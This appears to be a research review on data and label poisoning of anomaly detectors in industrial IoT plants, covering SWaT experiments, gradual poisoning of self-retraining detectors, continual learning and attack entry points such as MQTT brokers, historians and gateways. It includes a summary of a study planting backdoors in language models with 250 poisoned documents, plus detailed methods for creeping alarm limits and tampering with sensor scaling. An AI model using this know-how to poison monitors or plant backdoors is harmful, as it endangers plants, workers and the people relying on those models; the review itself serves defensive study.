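None of these injections was optimized against a particular detector, so PCA's good result is weak evidence that it would withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite work by Rubinstein and colleagues that poisoned PCA-based detectors. *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that dummy network traffic in that work raised the share of missed attacks to 28 percent within one training period, and above 70 percent when the poisoning continued over several.

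### How far to trust the 1 percent result

The full training pool had about 276,700 normal rows, so a 1 percent budget was about 2,770 rows, or 46 minutes of data at one row a second. That budget applies to PCA, HBOS, CBLOF, isolation forest and the plain autoencoder. To save computing time, the researchers trained KNN, LOF, ABOD, MCD and the one-class SVM on a random sample of 50,000 rows. If they drew the sample from the contaminated pool, it contained about 500 attack rows.

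The 500 injected rows amount to eight minutes of data, spread across the recorded attacks. The researchers divided the rows at random into training, validation and test sets, then drew the injected rows at random from all attack rows in the training set. At one row a second, the recording contains about 15 hours of attacks, so 500 rows are about one for every two minutes. A twelve-minute attack would contribute six or seven. Many of the attack readings in the test set would thus have had several near-copies in the training data, taken from the same attack a minute or two earlier or later, and KNN needs only five.

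A real mistake would probably involve fewer attacks. If an engineer exports the wrong 46 minutes from the historian, the rows come from one or two attacks. A neighbour-based detector might then miss those attacks when they recur but still catch the others, so its overall F1 score would fall much less. The random division probably also inflates these detectors' clean scores, because most normal test readings have a training row from a few seconds before or after. A fairer test would inject some whole attacks into the training data and test on the rest.

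The results for similarity-targeted injection fit this explanation. At low budgets it often did less damage than random injection, presumably because the attack rows nearest the average represent only a few kinds of attack. At a budget of 10 percent, it severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD. That budget is about 27,700 rows, nearly three quarters of the attack rows available, so the selection must have included most kinds of attack.

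The LSTM autoencoder had a different protocol. The researchers kept its data in time order and tested it on the second half of the attack period, but they took the injected rows from the same random pool, which covers the whole period. Some injected rows were therefore almost certainly also test rows. The procedure also seems to join attack rows from unrelated moments into 30-row windows, creating sequences that no plant would produce. The fall to 0.440 at 1 percent is probably the least reliable of the four headline figures.

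The study may understate the harm for two other reasons. First, the researchers reset each contaminated detector's threshold using clean validation data with labelled attacks. A plant that uses a normal-only detector because it has no labelled attacks would have to set the threshold some other way, possibly from the contaminated data itself. Second, the clean pool includes normal rows from the attack period, so it probably contains some of the disturbance that followed each attack, and the "clean" scores may already reflect some contamination.

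The test covers one plant, and most of the detectors ran with default or nearly default settings. It is good evidence that the same level of contamination can be disastrous for one detector and harmless for another. It falls well short of showing that 46 minutes of mislabelled data would disable detection at a working plant.

### Earlier tests on network traffic and wearables

Before 2026, most label-flipping tests on IoT data targeted network intrusion detection models, which learn from traffic records labelled "normal" or "attack" rather than from pressure or vibration readings. *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* used ToN_IoT, a public set of 461,043 traffic records, and the older UNSW-NB15. *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT* (Papadopoulos, Thornewill von Essen and colleagues, 2021)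 tested attacks on an SVM trained on Bot-IoT, a recording of simulated attacks on IoT devices. *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT* (Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues) used 20,000 records from Bot-IoT. *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS* (Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2023) tested deep networks.

Only one of these earlier studies used physical sensors. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) flipped labels in smartphone motion data from 30 volunteers who walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood and lay down.

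| Kind of data | Study | Model | Wrong labels | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic (ToN_IoT) | *Robustness Evaluations of Sustainable Machine Learning Models against Data Poisoning Attacks* | Best of four models | 5, 10, 20, 30% | Accuracy from over 99% to 95, 90, 80, 70% |
| Network traffic (Bot-IoT) | Papadopoulos and colleagues | Linear SVM | 50% | Accuracy from 99.9% to 44% (random flips) or 61% (flips nearest the boundary) |
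| Network traffic (Bot-IoT) | Abrishami and colleagues | RBF SVM, most obvious labels flipped | 5, 10, 20, 50% | Accuracy from 99% to 95, 89, 80, 48% |
| Network traffic | Mohammadian and colleagues | Deep networks | 70% | Accuracy from 97% to 29% |
| Wearable sensors | Shahid and colleagues | Neural network | 1, 5, 10, 30% | Accuracy from 94% to 93, 77, 71, 19% |
| Wearable sensors | Shahid and colleagues | Random forest | 1, 5, 10, 30% | Accuracy from 92% to 92, 84, 80, 27% |
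| Industrial plant (SWaT) | Ozbek and colleagues | KNN | 1% | F1 from 0.848 to 0.335 |
| Industrial plant (SWaT) | Ozbek and colleagues | PCA | 1 to 10% | F1 from 0.813 to 0.768 at worst |

In the first row, accuracy falls by about one percentage point for each percent of wrong labels, but a perfect model would produce the same figures if the test labels were also wrong. For example, it would score 95 percent if 5 percent of the test labels were false. The 2020 study used tenfold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, and its flipped labels may well have been in those tenths too. The figures therefore may not support the study's conclusion that its models are not robust to any level of poisoning.

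The reported detection rates allow a check on this. Suppose that a share a of the records are real attacks, somebody flips a share f of all labels at random, and the model still classifies every record correctly. Measured against the altered labels, its detection rate will be

a(1 − f) / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f)

At 5 percent flipped labels, the neural network's detection rate on ToN_IoT was 91.3 percent, which would mean that about 36 percent of the records were attacks. Using that share, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 69 percent at 20 percent flips and 56 percent at 30 percent. The study reports 68.3 percent for gradient boosting (a method that adds up many small trees) at 20 percent, and 56.5 percent for the random forest at 30 percent. So the stronger models had probably learned to classify the traffic almost as well as before, and the apparent loss came mainly from scoring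 them against flipped labels. A fourth model, naive Bayes, did get much worse. At 30 percent flips, its accuracy was only 51 percent because it classified nearly everything as an attack.

The Bot-IoT results have a different problem, a shortage of normal traffic. Papadopoulos and colleagues' training sample had only 370 normal records out of 2.9 million. Flipping 5 percent of the labels at random would relabel about 147,000 attack records as normal, so over 99 percent of the "normal" labels would be false. They report the SVM's accuracy without poisoning as 85.9 percent in one place and 99.9 percent in another, and find no steady relation between the number of random flips and the damage. Their result for 50 percent random flips is uninformative in any case, because when there are two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information about the true class.

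Abrishami and colleagues took a smaller sample to reduce this imbalance, but only 477 of its 20,000 records were benign. Flipping 5 percent of the labels changes 1,000 of them, more than twice the number of benign records. A classifier that labeled every record an attack would be right 97.6 percent of the time on this data. A linear SVM performed nearly the same when the researchers flipped the labels of the 5 percent of records it classified most confidently, with 97 percent accuracy, 97 percent precision and 100 percent recall.

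In their second, more informative experiment, they flipped labels from only one type of attack at a time, and the resulting model's errors were increasingly of that type. For reconnaissance traffic, in which an intruder scans a network for weak points, overall accuracy fell from 91 percent at the 25 percent level to 78 percent at the 30 percent level. Reconnaissance made up about a third of the records, so if all the new errors were of that type, the model was missing well over half of the reconnaissance records.

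The wearable data is closer to a machine's vibration signal. Flipping 1 percent of its labels had little effect. At 5 percent, the accuracy of a single decision tree fell from 86 to 65 percent, while that of a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, fell only from 92 to 84 percent. One would expect this smaller drop from averaging over local models.

The results at higher levels are hard to believe, though. Shahid and colleagues picked labels at random and replaced them with random other activities, so with 30 percent of labels changed, about seven in ten labels for each activity were still right. Yet every model did little better than the 17 percent accuracy expected from guessing among six activities. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reported much smaller losses on images of handwritten digits. With 20 percent of labels flipped,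 its random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and logistic regression, a simple linear model, lost about seven. Perhaps the flips in the wearable study were less random than the description suggests, or the experiment contained an error.

### Fault diagnosis and visual inspection

Few published studies test the effect of wrong labels in fault diagnosis, even though this is where plants depend most on written labels. *Deep Hierarchical Knowledge Loss for Fault Intensity Diagnosis* (2026) takes the usual approach. It trains networks on recordings of cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing in a liquid) and of bearing faults, and assumes that every label is correct. It acknowledges that label errors are inevitable in practice but leaves them to future research.

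*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies deliberate poisoning. Its attack plants a trigger that causes a model to classify a fault as normal. The attack alters readings but keeps the labels correct, so checking the labels alone would not find it.

*IMPACT* (2026) adds evidence from time series in general. It moved some anomalies from the test data into the supposedly normal training data, at contamination rates of 2 to 10 percent. Detectors that treated all unlabelled data as normal got steadily worse, missing more of the anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones. This supports the reading of the SWaT results above that the harm depends on how closely the injected rows match the later attacks.

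Researchers have repeatedly tested how defective parts among the "sound" training images affect visual inspection. Such errors are realistic, since human inspectors can miss up to 25 percent of certain defect types, according to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025). The study replaced 4, 8 and 16 percent of the normal training images with defective ones in 15 product categories. It measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random defective part as more suspicious than a random sound one (guessing gives 50 percent).

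The best detector's score fell from 89.2 percent to 87.3, 86.3 and 84.7. Its score for locating the defect within the image fell more, by about nine points at the 4 percent level and only about two more after that. One weak detector improved, possibly because moving defective images out of the test set changed the test.

These losses are small compared with those of KNN on SWaT, but some inspection systems work on the same principle as KNN. PatchCore, for example, stores features of small image patches from defect-free parts and compares new patches with them. *SoftPatch+* (2024) found it very sensitive to contamination. When the researchers added 10 percent defective images to MVTec, a standard collection of product photographs, PaDiM and other methods that summarize normal patches by a bell-shaped distribution lost significantly less than PatchCore, which matches the pattern on SWaT.

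*SoftPatch+* also reports that the losses were not disastrous as long as the injected images were not in the test set. Two scratched pump housings may look different, whereas two readings taken a minute apart during the same attack can be almost identical. This could be why 4 percent contamination did so little harm in visual inspection while 1 percent did so much in SWaT.

The ranking of methods isn't settled, however. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) tested the same two methods on MVTec with 10, 15 and 20 percent contamination. PaDiM did better than PatchCore on carpets but much worse on transistors, where its AUROC was 0.41 at 10 percent and 0.20 at 20 percent. Scores below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate defective transistors as more normal than sound ones. Something other than contamination may have contributed to these low scores. On bottles,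 a third method called DestSeg had a perfect score at all three levels. A factory would have to test its own product to know how much contamination its detector can withstand.

### Does the count or the share matter?

Research on language models suggests that an attacker may not need more wrong labels to poison a larger archive, although most of these studies state their budgets as percentages, which implies the opposite. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. At each size, 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor that made the model useless whenever a trigger appeared, while 100 documents did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

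Wrong labels on 250 readings would not necessarily poison a pump monitor. A backdoor depends on a trigger that hardly ever occurs in honest data, so almost none of the clean text contradicts the poisoned documents, however much of it the developers add. An ordinary bearing fault has no such trigger. If somebody labels 250 readings of that fault "healthy" and 5,000 similar readings are correctly labelled "bearing fault", the model will normally learn the correct label.

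The attackers in the language-model study also wrote whole documents, while an attacker who flips labels can change only the labels, not the readings. 250 is also a large number when recorded faults are as rare as they are in the sterilizers' service log.

Even fewer poisoned examples can be enough when no other training data contradicts them. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model or a simple neural network with high probability and no significant loss in normal performance. The attacker doesn't need to know any individual training example, but must know rough limits on the range of the inputs and some details of the training, and be able to choose the poisoned example's measurements. In a plant, a range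 check on incoming readings might reject an example that lies far from normal operation.

Network traffic gives an attacker more freedom. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) planted backdoors in intrusion detectors by contributing harmless traffic with a hidden trigger. The attack succeeded when this traffic made up 1 percent or less of the training data.

For ordinary errors without a trigger, whether the count or the share of wrong labels matters more depends on the type of model. Suppose five attack rows get into the 50,000 rows that a KNN detector stores. If the plant adds 450,000 clean rows, the false share falls from 0.01 to 0.001 percent, but the five rows are still just as close to the next attack of that type. The detector will probably miss that attack either way, so the count matters more. The share matters more for PCA, because it summarizes the whole pool and ten times as much clean data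 reduces the influence of the five rows to about a tenth.

Many classifiers fall in between. For instance, when the RBF classifier in the 2012 tests had more training data, both a larger number and a larger share of its labels had to be wrong to ruin it.

When a model reads data in windows, the share of false data depends on whether one counts rows or windows. If 1 percent of rows are false and scattered at random, about 26 percent of all 30-row windows contain at least one of them. If the same rows form one unbroken block, only a little over 1 percent of windows do. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) gives an extreme case. In the public data set TODS, about 74 percent of training windows contain an anomaly, although the share of anomalous points can be far lower. The paper's detector still achieved strong results on that data. A separate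 stress test in the paper kept clean windows in the majority throughout, so it cannot show what happens when most of the windows a detector treats as normal are contaminated.

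## What happens when a model retrains on data it has labelled itself?

If a plant retrains its detector on every reading that raised no alarm, the detector supplies its own labels. Each reading it passes as normal joins the training data, and the next version accepts readings slightly further from the original range. After enough rounds, the detector can accept a serious fault as normal. Either a sensor falsified by an attacker or slow wear on the equipment can cause this.

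Ozbek and colleagues put attack rows straight into a stored archive, including rows that a working detector would have flagged. In a self-labelling loop, every false reading must first get past the current detector. This slows the attacker down but removes the need for access to the archive.

### How small steps move a limit

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed one of the simplest detectors that can learn this way. It stores the average c of its past readings and raises an alarm if a new reading is more than a fixed distance r from that average. In one version, each accepted reading x changes the average to

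c′ = c + (x − c)/n

where n is the number of readings in the detector's memory.

Suppose a pump monitor takes one reading an hour, with an average of 2.0 mm/s, an r of 1.0 and a memory of 100 readings. It accepts readings from 1.0 to 3.0 mm/s. A reading of 6.0, from a badly worn bearing, raises an alarm and never enters the training data. But an intruder who controls the sensor can report 3.0, which the monitor accepts and trains on. This moves the average to 2.01 and the upper limit to 3.01, so the next false reading can be slightly higher.

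| False readings accepted | Average (mm/s) | Upper limit (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 3.01 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 300 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

After 300 hours (12.5 days), the monitor accepts 6.0 mm/s without ever having raised an alarm. If it discards its oldest reading each time instead of reducing the weight of all of them, about 170 false readings are enough to produce the same result.

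A monitor that keeps every reading is much harder to move, because each new reading counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov cite an earlier proof, by Nelson and Joseph, that the number of false readings needed then grows exponentially with the distance moved. In the example, it would take about 1,900 false readings to raise the limit to 6.0 mm/s and about 40,000 to raise it to 9.0 mm/s. If the monitor kept only 100 readings, raising the limit to 9.0 mm/s would take only 600 false ones. However, a monitor that keeps every reading is just as slow to follow genuine changes, which it was retrained to do.

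The same arithmetic applies when a sensor accurately measures a failing bearing. If the vibration rises steadily, the average lags behind it by n times the hourly rise. A bearing that takes three weeks to go from 2.0 to 6.0 mm/s rises by about 0.008 mm/s an hour, so the average stays about 0.8 mm/s behind and the monitor never raises an alarm. A monitor with a memory of 1,000 readings would detect this failure but miss one that developed ten times as slowly.

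Kloft and Laskov also prove that an attacker's gain has a strict upper bound under certain constraints. One is a cap on the attacker's share of the data. If a share a of the readings is false and the monitor accepts all the honest ones, these pull the average back, and it stops moving at a distance of

r × a/(1 − a)

from its true value. With one false reading in ten, that is 0.11 mm/s. This is reassuring for a web server, where the attacker is one visitor among many, and Kloft and Laskov ran their experiments on web traffic. It is little help against a compromised vibration sensor, which supplies all of its own readings.

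The attacker must also avoid false alarms. Once the average has passed 3.0 mm/s, a healthy reading of 2.0 mm/s is far enough below it to raise an alarm, so the attacker can't go back to reporting true values without alerting the staff. This simple monitor has only one centre, so it can't accept both 2.0 and 6.0 mm/s as normal, but a neural network could.

### Seven attacks on a retrained neural network

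In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues tried gradual poisoning on an autoencoder detector trained on SWaT data. The attacker controlled one water-level sensor, whose false values reached both the PLC and the detector. Only data that raised no alarm went into retraining. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector accepted the planned false readings and raised no alarm on normal data.

The researchers chose seven of SWaT's recorded attacks, each of which falsified a tank level to make the tank overflow or run dry. In two of them the reported level rose or fell by a millimetre a second, and in the other five it jumped. The recordings contain the false levels but not the true ones, and the researchers had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by making the same changes to normal data.

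The researchers compared two ways of preparing the false data. The simpler one, interpolation, blends the normal signal with the planned attack and moves as close to the attack as it can without the current detector flagging the data. The other estimates how a change in the false data would alter the network after retraining, then adjusts the data accordingly. Each method could run for up to 300 rounds. The autoencoder processed windows of consecutive readings, and the researchers varied the window length.

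| Window length | Interpolation: attacks that succeeded | Sequences needed | Gradient method: attacks that succeeded | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

These numbers are small because they count sequences, each of which holds many readings. A sequence has to cover at least one full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying, or it would look abnormal. In the study's tests on artificial signals, each sequence had 1,000 readings and the original training set was only ten sequences long, so eleven false sequences would have outnumbered the original data. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker often needed more false data than the detector had training data, which they regard as a sign of some inherent robustness.

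So the SWaT result suggests that a large amount of false data can enter a training set unnoticed when the detector is the only check on it. The result is poor evidence that a few wrong labels are enough to poison a model.

Time also limits the attacker. Kravchik and colleagues retrained the detector after every sequence. At a plant that retrains weekly, 11 sequences would take 11 weeks and 39 would take nine months. At a plant that retrains monthly, 39 would take more than three years. They expect that natural drift would spoil such a long campaign or that an operator would notice it.

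The table mixes results from two alarm thresholds. The default threshold allowed an error of 0.2, on a scale where each sensor's normal range is 1. This made some attacks too easy, and the two creeping attacks needed only one or two sequences at every window length. The researchers therefore retested both creeping attacks and one of the abrupt attacks at a threshold of 0.1, and the table gives those results. The attack that interpolation failed to hide was one of the creeping attacks at 0.1. The four attacks tested only at 0.2 give a cleaner measure of the effect of longer windows. For these, interpolation needed one or two sequences at window length 2 and 5 to 32 at length 30.

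### What stricter alarms and longer windows cost

A stricter threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps. For one attack that reported a tank as too full, lowering the threshold increased the number of sequences the attacker needed, and below a certain value the attack no longer worked. Across the entire SWaT recording, a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms.

A working plant may have less room than SWaT to tighten its alarm threshold. SWaT's normal data covers a single week, so it doesn't include seasonal changes or worn seals, and a threshold that suits that week could raise false alarms later in the year. In a self-labelling loop, readings that raise an alarm are also left out of the next training set, so a threshold that is too strict stops the model from adapting to genuine drift.

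Longer windows slightly reduced accuracy. The F1 score for detecting all SWaT attacks was 0.846 with a window of one reading and between 0.824 and 0.831 with windows of 10 to 40. The trade-off seems worthwhile on SWaT, but longer windows did not always help on the artificial signals. In one comparison, a detector with a window of 22 failed after three sequences, while one with a window of 2 lasted for five.

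Kravchik and colleagues got more protection by running both of those detectors together, so that either could raise the alarm. The attacker then needed 12 sequences. A slightly larger attack needed 62 sequences against the pair, compared with eight against the short-window detector alone and five against the long-window one. The researchers tested this only on artificial signals. A drawback is that operators receive the false alarms of both detectors.

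The network's design also limited the attack, because its final layer could not produce values beyond a fixed range and retraining could not teach it to reproduce readings far outside that range. This limit does not stop false readings that look ordinary, such as a moderate level reported for a tank that is about to overflow. On the artificial signals, an attacker could shift a reading by up to 0.9 of the normal range if the result stayed within that range, but by at most 0.5 if the result rose above it.

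### Why an earlier study found the opposite

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had tested ten SWaT attacks on a similar autoencoder, using the same two methods, and could not hide any of them at full strength (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020, *Can't Boil This Frog*). They reached a much more reassuring conclusion, that detectors based on a plant's physics "cannot easily be manipulated".

Most of these attacks involved extreme values, because the 2020 study used the false readings exactly as SWaT had recorded them. One tank level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1.0. In two other attacks, a flow meter's readings fell below the lowest value in training by more than 22 times the meter's normal range. In the 2021 simulations, the false level never differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range.

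Kravchik and Shabtai then weakened the attacks, and four of the ten now got past the detector with at most two poisoning sequences. One of the four needed no poisoning because it was already below the alarm threshold, and halving the threshold stopped it. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three, and the researchers recommend this as a defence.

The later results cast doubt on that recommendation. For two of the three attacks, the 2021 study used the same four signals and interpolation succeeded at every window length, so the extra signals can't have been decisive by themselves. In 2021 the researchers also knew the true signal underneath each simulated attack, so the false data could start from normal operation, whereas in 2020 they had to work backwards from the recorded attack. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered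 most.

Together, the two studies suggest that gradual poisoning can widen the set of readings a detector classifies as normal, but only moderately. Most of the readings that the 2020 detector did not learn to classify as normal would also fail a simple range check.

### When the plant reacts to the false readings

Both studies replayed recorded data, in which a false tank level has no effect on the pumps, whereas the controllers in a working plant respond to false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the 2021 work to the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with 41 measurements and, in this study, twenty controllers.

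In this simulation, a false flow reading makes a controller close a valve. The levels upstream and downstream then change, other controllers react, and the detector may raise an alarm about a signal that the attacker never touched. The attacker also has to avoid shutting down the plant too early, and the plant became easier to shut down after some poisoning.

The researchers dealt with this by training one extra model to forecast how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns. With these models, all four of their attacks worked after 4 to 11 sequences. The detector had raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack without poisoning. With poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, immediately before the shutdown and too late to be useful. These results all come from interpolation because the gradient method was too erratic to use on the simulator.

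This shows that feedback from the controllers does not rule out gradual poisoning. But the data for one of the shutdown predictors came from 19,537 simulated runs, and an intruder cannot rehearse thousands of shutdowns on a real plant. The intruder would need an accurate simulator of that plant as well as full knowledge of the detector.

The 2022 study also tested how much the attacker's knowledge matters. False data prepared for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network, although it did weaken that network's response by a similar amount. A different training procedure was much less of an obstacle. The false data had worked in 16 of 30 settings against the procedure the attacker expected, and in those 16 it also worked 13 times against one alternative and 9 times against another. (The study gives these success rates as 40 and 28 percent, apparently because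 it divided by 32 instead of 16.)

The results on two more water datasets resembled those for SWaT. Interpolation needed one to eight sequences and failed only at window length 30.

### Labels from users and from the model's own predictions

Some systems ask people for labels while running. In *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups*, Bugeja and Persson (2022) studied a "smart campus" room with a camera, a climate sensor and networked lights. People in the room used a phone app to report what was going on, such as a meeting or silence, and the system learned from their reports. An attacker with access to the app could flip labels without tampering with any sensor.

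The researchers flipped labels in 35 percent of the training data and trained five classifiers to recognize the false reports. The best, a random forest, was right 98 percent of the time. They did not measure how much the flipped labels harmed the model that recognizes activities, so the study does not show how many flipped labels it would take to harm that model.

The 98 percent figure is also weaker than it sounds. The data set had 600 records, some of them from a simulator, and the published scores are consistent with one error in a test on 43 records. The false reports followed fixed rules, such as a meeting before 8 a.m. or after 7 p.m., or a report from someone other than the two usual users. Bugeja and Persson admit that a few lines of ordinary code could have caught them. Neither of these two signs would appear if an intruder used a regular user's account during working hours.

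Industrial software can have a similar channel if it files a reading as normal whenever an operator dismisses the alarm as false. The training data then includes readings that the detector had flagged as abnormal, so the limit can move in larger steps. In the pump example, one dismissed reading of 6.0 mm/s moves the average by 0.04 mm/s, four times as far as a false reading of 3.0 mm/s. A tired operator who dismisses a series of true alarms could move the limit as far in days as an attacker at the sensor could in weeks.

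A classifier can also label new readings itself. In self-training, the software adds the readings that the classifier labelled most confidently to the training data, which can turn a small error into a large one. In the decision-tree example, one leaf had 16 "healthy" labels and 14 "faulty" ones after somebody changed four labels. If the software adds the next 120 readings that reach this leaf to the training data with the tree's own label, "healthy", the leaf has 136 "healthy" labels out of 150. The tree's confidence at that leaf rises from 53 to 91 percent without anyone examining another bearing.

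Correcting the four wrong labels before the self-training would have returned the leaf to "faulty", but doing so now would still leave 132 "healthy" labels against 18 "faulty" ones. An engineer would have to find and remove every label that the tree produced after the error, or go back to an earlier version of the data and the model.

Requiring high confidence prevents the simplest form of this. With a cut-off at 90 percent, the leaf, which was only 53 percent confident, would have added nothing. The cut-off would also exclude the borderline readings that gradual poisoning depends on. But these readings often reveal genuine drift, and a large neural network can be highly confident about a fault it has memorized as healthy.

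### Models that update without starting over

Retraining on the whole archive becomes slower as the archive grows. In continual learning, the software instead updates the existing model with each new batch of data. Neural networks updated this way tend to lose what they learned earlier, so many systems keep a small sample of old examples, called a replay buffer, and mix it into every update. If an example in the buffer has a wrong label, the model trains on that label again at each update.

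In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded network traffic that arrived in four batches. Flipping labels in the buffer at a budget of 1 percent reduced the detector's accuracy from 99.95 percent to 0.53 percent.

That is the most dramatic figure in this area, but it's hard to interpret. The same detector scored 0.52 percent with no replay buffer, so the flipped labels may only have cancelled the buffer's benefit. The 1 percent may also describe the size of the buffer rather than the share of its labels that were wrong. An accuracy below 1 percent would also be obvious to anyone who tested the model. The study's backdoor attack is more worrying in practice because it kept overall accuracy above 97 percent while letting through 95 to 100 percent of the traffic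 with the attacker's trigger.

Systems without a buffer have a different weakness. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) considers an attacker who can reach only one batch in the series. It points out that most standard defences are unsuitable here because they assume that only a small fraction of the training data is false. If a pump's sensor reads wrongly throughout March, the false readings are about 8 percent of the year's data from that sensor but all of the March batch. A filter that looks for outliers within that batch has no correct readings to use for comparison.

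*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that compares each batch of data with earlier ones. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the noise in the data, learning still converges on the right answer if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total number. An intruder who gets in only a few times would meet that condition, but a sensor that stays compromised would not, because it poisons every batch.

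## How can false labels and readings enter through IoT connections?

Where an attacker gets in determines which kind of poisoning is possible, how many examples it affects and what evidence it leaves. A compromised vibration sensor can supply false readings until somebody replaces it, but it cannot change the record "bearing replaced" in the maintenance system. An intruder in the maintenance system can change that record, and with it two weeks of labels, but not the sensor readings.

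The table follows the data from the pump to the training program. It assumes one reading a second and is based on how such systems generally work, not on recorded attacks.

| Entry point | What an intruder could alter | How many examples | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field sensor or transmitter | Readings, and implicit labels if the plant trains on whatever raised no alarm | One signal, 86,400 readings a day | Little in the historian, which holds only the false values; a hand-held instrument or a related sensor may disagree |
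| Gateway or message broker | Readings, timestamps and machine names, and any labels sent the same way | Every signal that passes through, perhaps a whole production line | Connection logs; a mismatch with values in the PLC |
| Historian | Stored readings and equipment states, including old ones | Up to the whole archive | Database logs and backups, unless the intruder can edit those too |
| Annotation screen | Labels, directly or by misleading the person who enters them | One event per entry, which may cover thousands of readings | A user name and a time, which look ordinary if the account is real |
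| Maintenance and production records | Labels | 150 per log line in the sterilizer study | Edit history; a conflict with invoices or the stock of spare parts |
| Removable media | Readings, labels or both, in exported files | The whole file, perhaps a month of data | A changed checksum, if somebody recorded the original one |
| Supplier or cloud pipeline | Readings, labels, the training program and the finished model | All of them, possibly for several customers | Mostly in the supplier's logs, which the plant may never see |

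A supplier that trains one model for many plants adds a further route, through poisoned updates from partner sites.

### Weak points in protocols and archives

Many IoT devices send their readings by MQTT, a protocol in which a device publishes each message under a topic, such as "pump 7, vibration". A server called the broker forwards the message to every program subscribed to that topic. The message doesn't normally identify the device that published it. If the broker lets any connected device publish under any topic, a compromised thermometer can publish false vibration readings for pump 7. MQTT supports passwords and encryption, and most brokers can restrict which topics each device can publish under, but the operator has to set up these protections.

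OPC UA, another common industrial protocol, has more security built in. Programs can identify themselves with certificates and sign their messages, and each value can come with a timestamp and a status such as "good" or "bad". But the standard also permits connections without signatures or encryption, and engineers may choose those to get old equipment working. A "good" status means only that the device detected no problem with its own measurement, and a compromised device can mark any number "good".

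The original version of Modbus, a much older protocol, has no way to check who sent a command. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus values at 14,426 internet addresses between September and November 2025. Reading a value does not change it, but writing one could corrupt data. The attempts to write values came from a single machine.

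A gateway can also make labels wrong without changing them, because software matches repair entries to readings by machine number, date and time. Suppose a pump runs with a faulty bearing from 8 to 10 a.m., and the technician logs the fault correctly. If the gateway's clock is six hours slow, the historian stores the faulty readings under 2 to 4 a.m., and the training program labels them normal. It then attaches "bearing fault" to readings taken from 2 to 4 p.m., after the repair. At one reading per second, this produces 14,400 wrong labels, although the sensor values and log entries are correct. A missed change to summer time causes the same kind of error with a one-hour shift, so staff who found the problem would probably think it was an accident.

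Historians are vulnerable because they must accept old data. Gateways store readings during a network outage and send them afterwards, and engineers sometimes correct past values for good reasons. An intruder's changes to last year's readings can look much like either. Provenance, a record of where each value came from, who changed it and when, helps to distinguish them. But a historian row may contain only a value, a time and a status, and an exported training file may leave out the status. Nobody can then tell from the file whether a "healthy" label came from a technician, a default setting or an intruder.

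### What encryption and spare sensors can do

Encryption stops someone on the network between two devices from reading a message and, in the forms now common, from altering it unnoticed. A digital signature shows whose key signed the message. Neither shows whether a reading matches the pump's actual condition. If a worn bearing vibrates at 6.0 mm/s and a compromised sensor reports 2.0 mm/s, the sensor will encrypt and sign the false reading, and the historian will correctly verify that the sensor sent it. A sensor that has worked loose from the housing can also send false readings that pass these checks, without any intruder.

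Encryption protects readings only until a device decrypts them. A gateway usually has to decrypt messages to convert them from one protocol to another, and it then encrypts the result again. An intruder on the gateway can change readings between the two steps. The training program could detect the change if the sensor's own signature stayed attached to the data all the way there. But gateways often average or rescale readings, and the sensor's signature doesn't cover the resulting numbers.

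Part of the path is not encrypted. The transmitter on the pump uses a scale factor to convert an electrical signal into a reading. If someone halves that factor, the transmitter reports 1.0 mm/s for a healthy pump at 2.0 mm/s and 3.0 mm/s for a badly worn one at 6.0 mm/s. The simple monitor in the earlier example accepted everything from 1.0 to 3.0 mm/s, so it would not raise an alarm for either pump.

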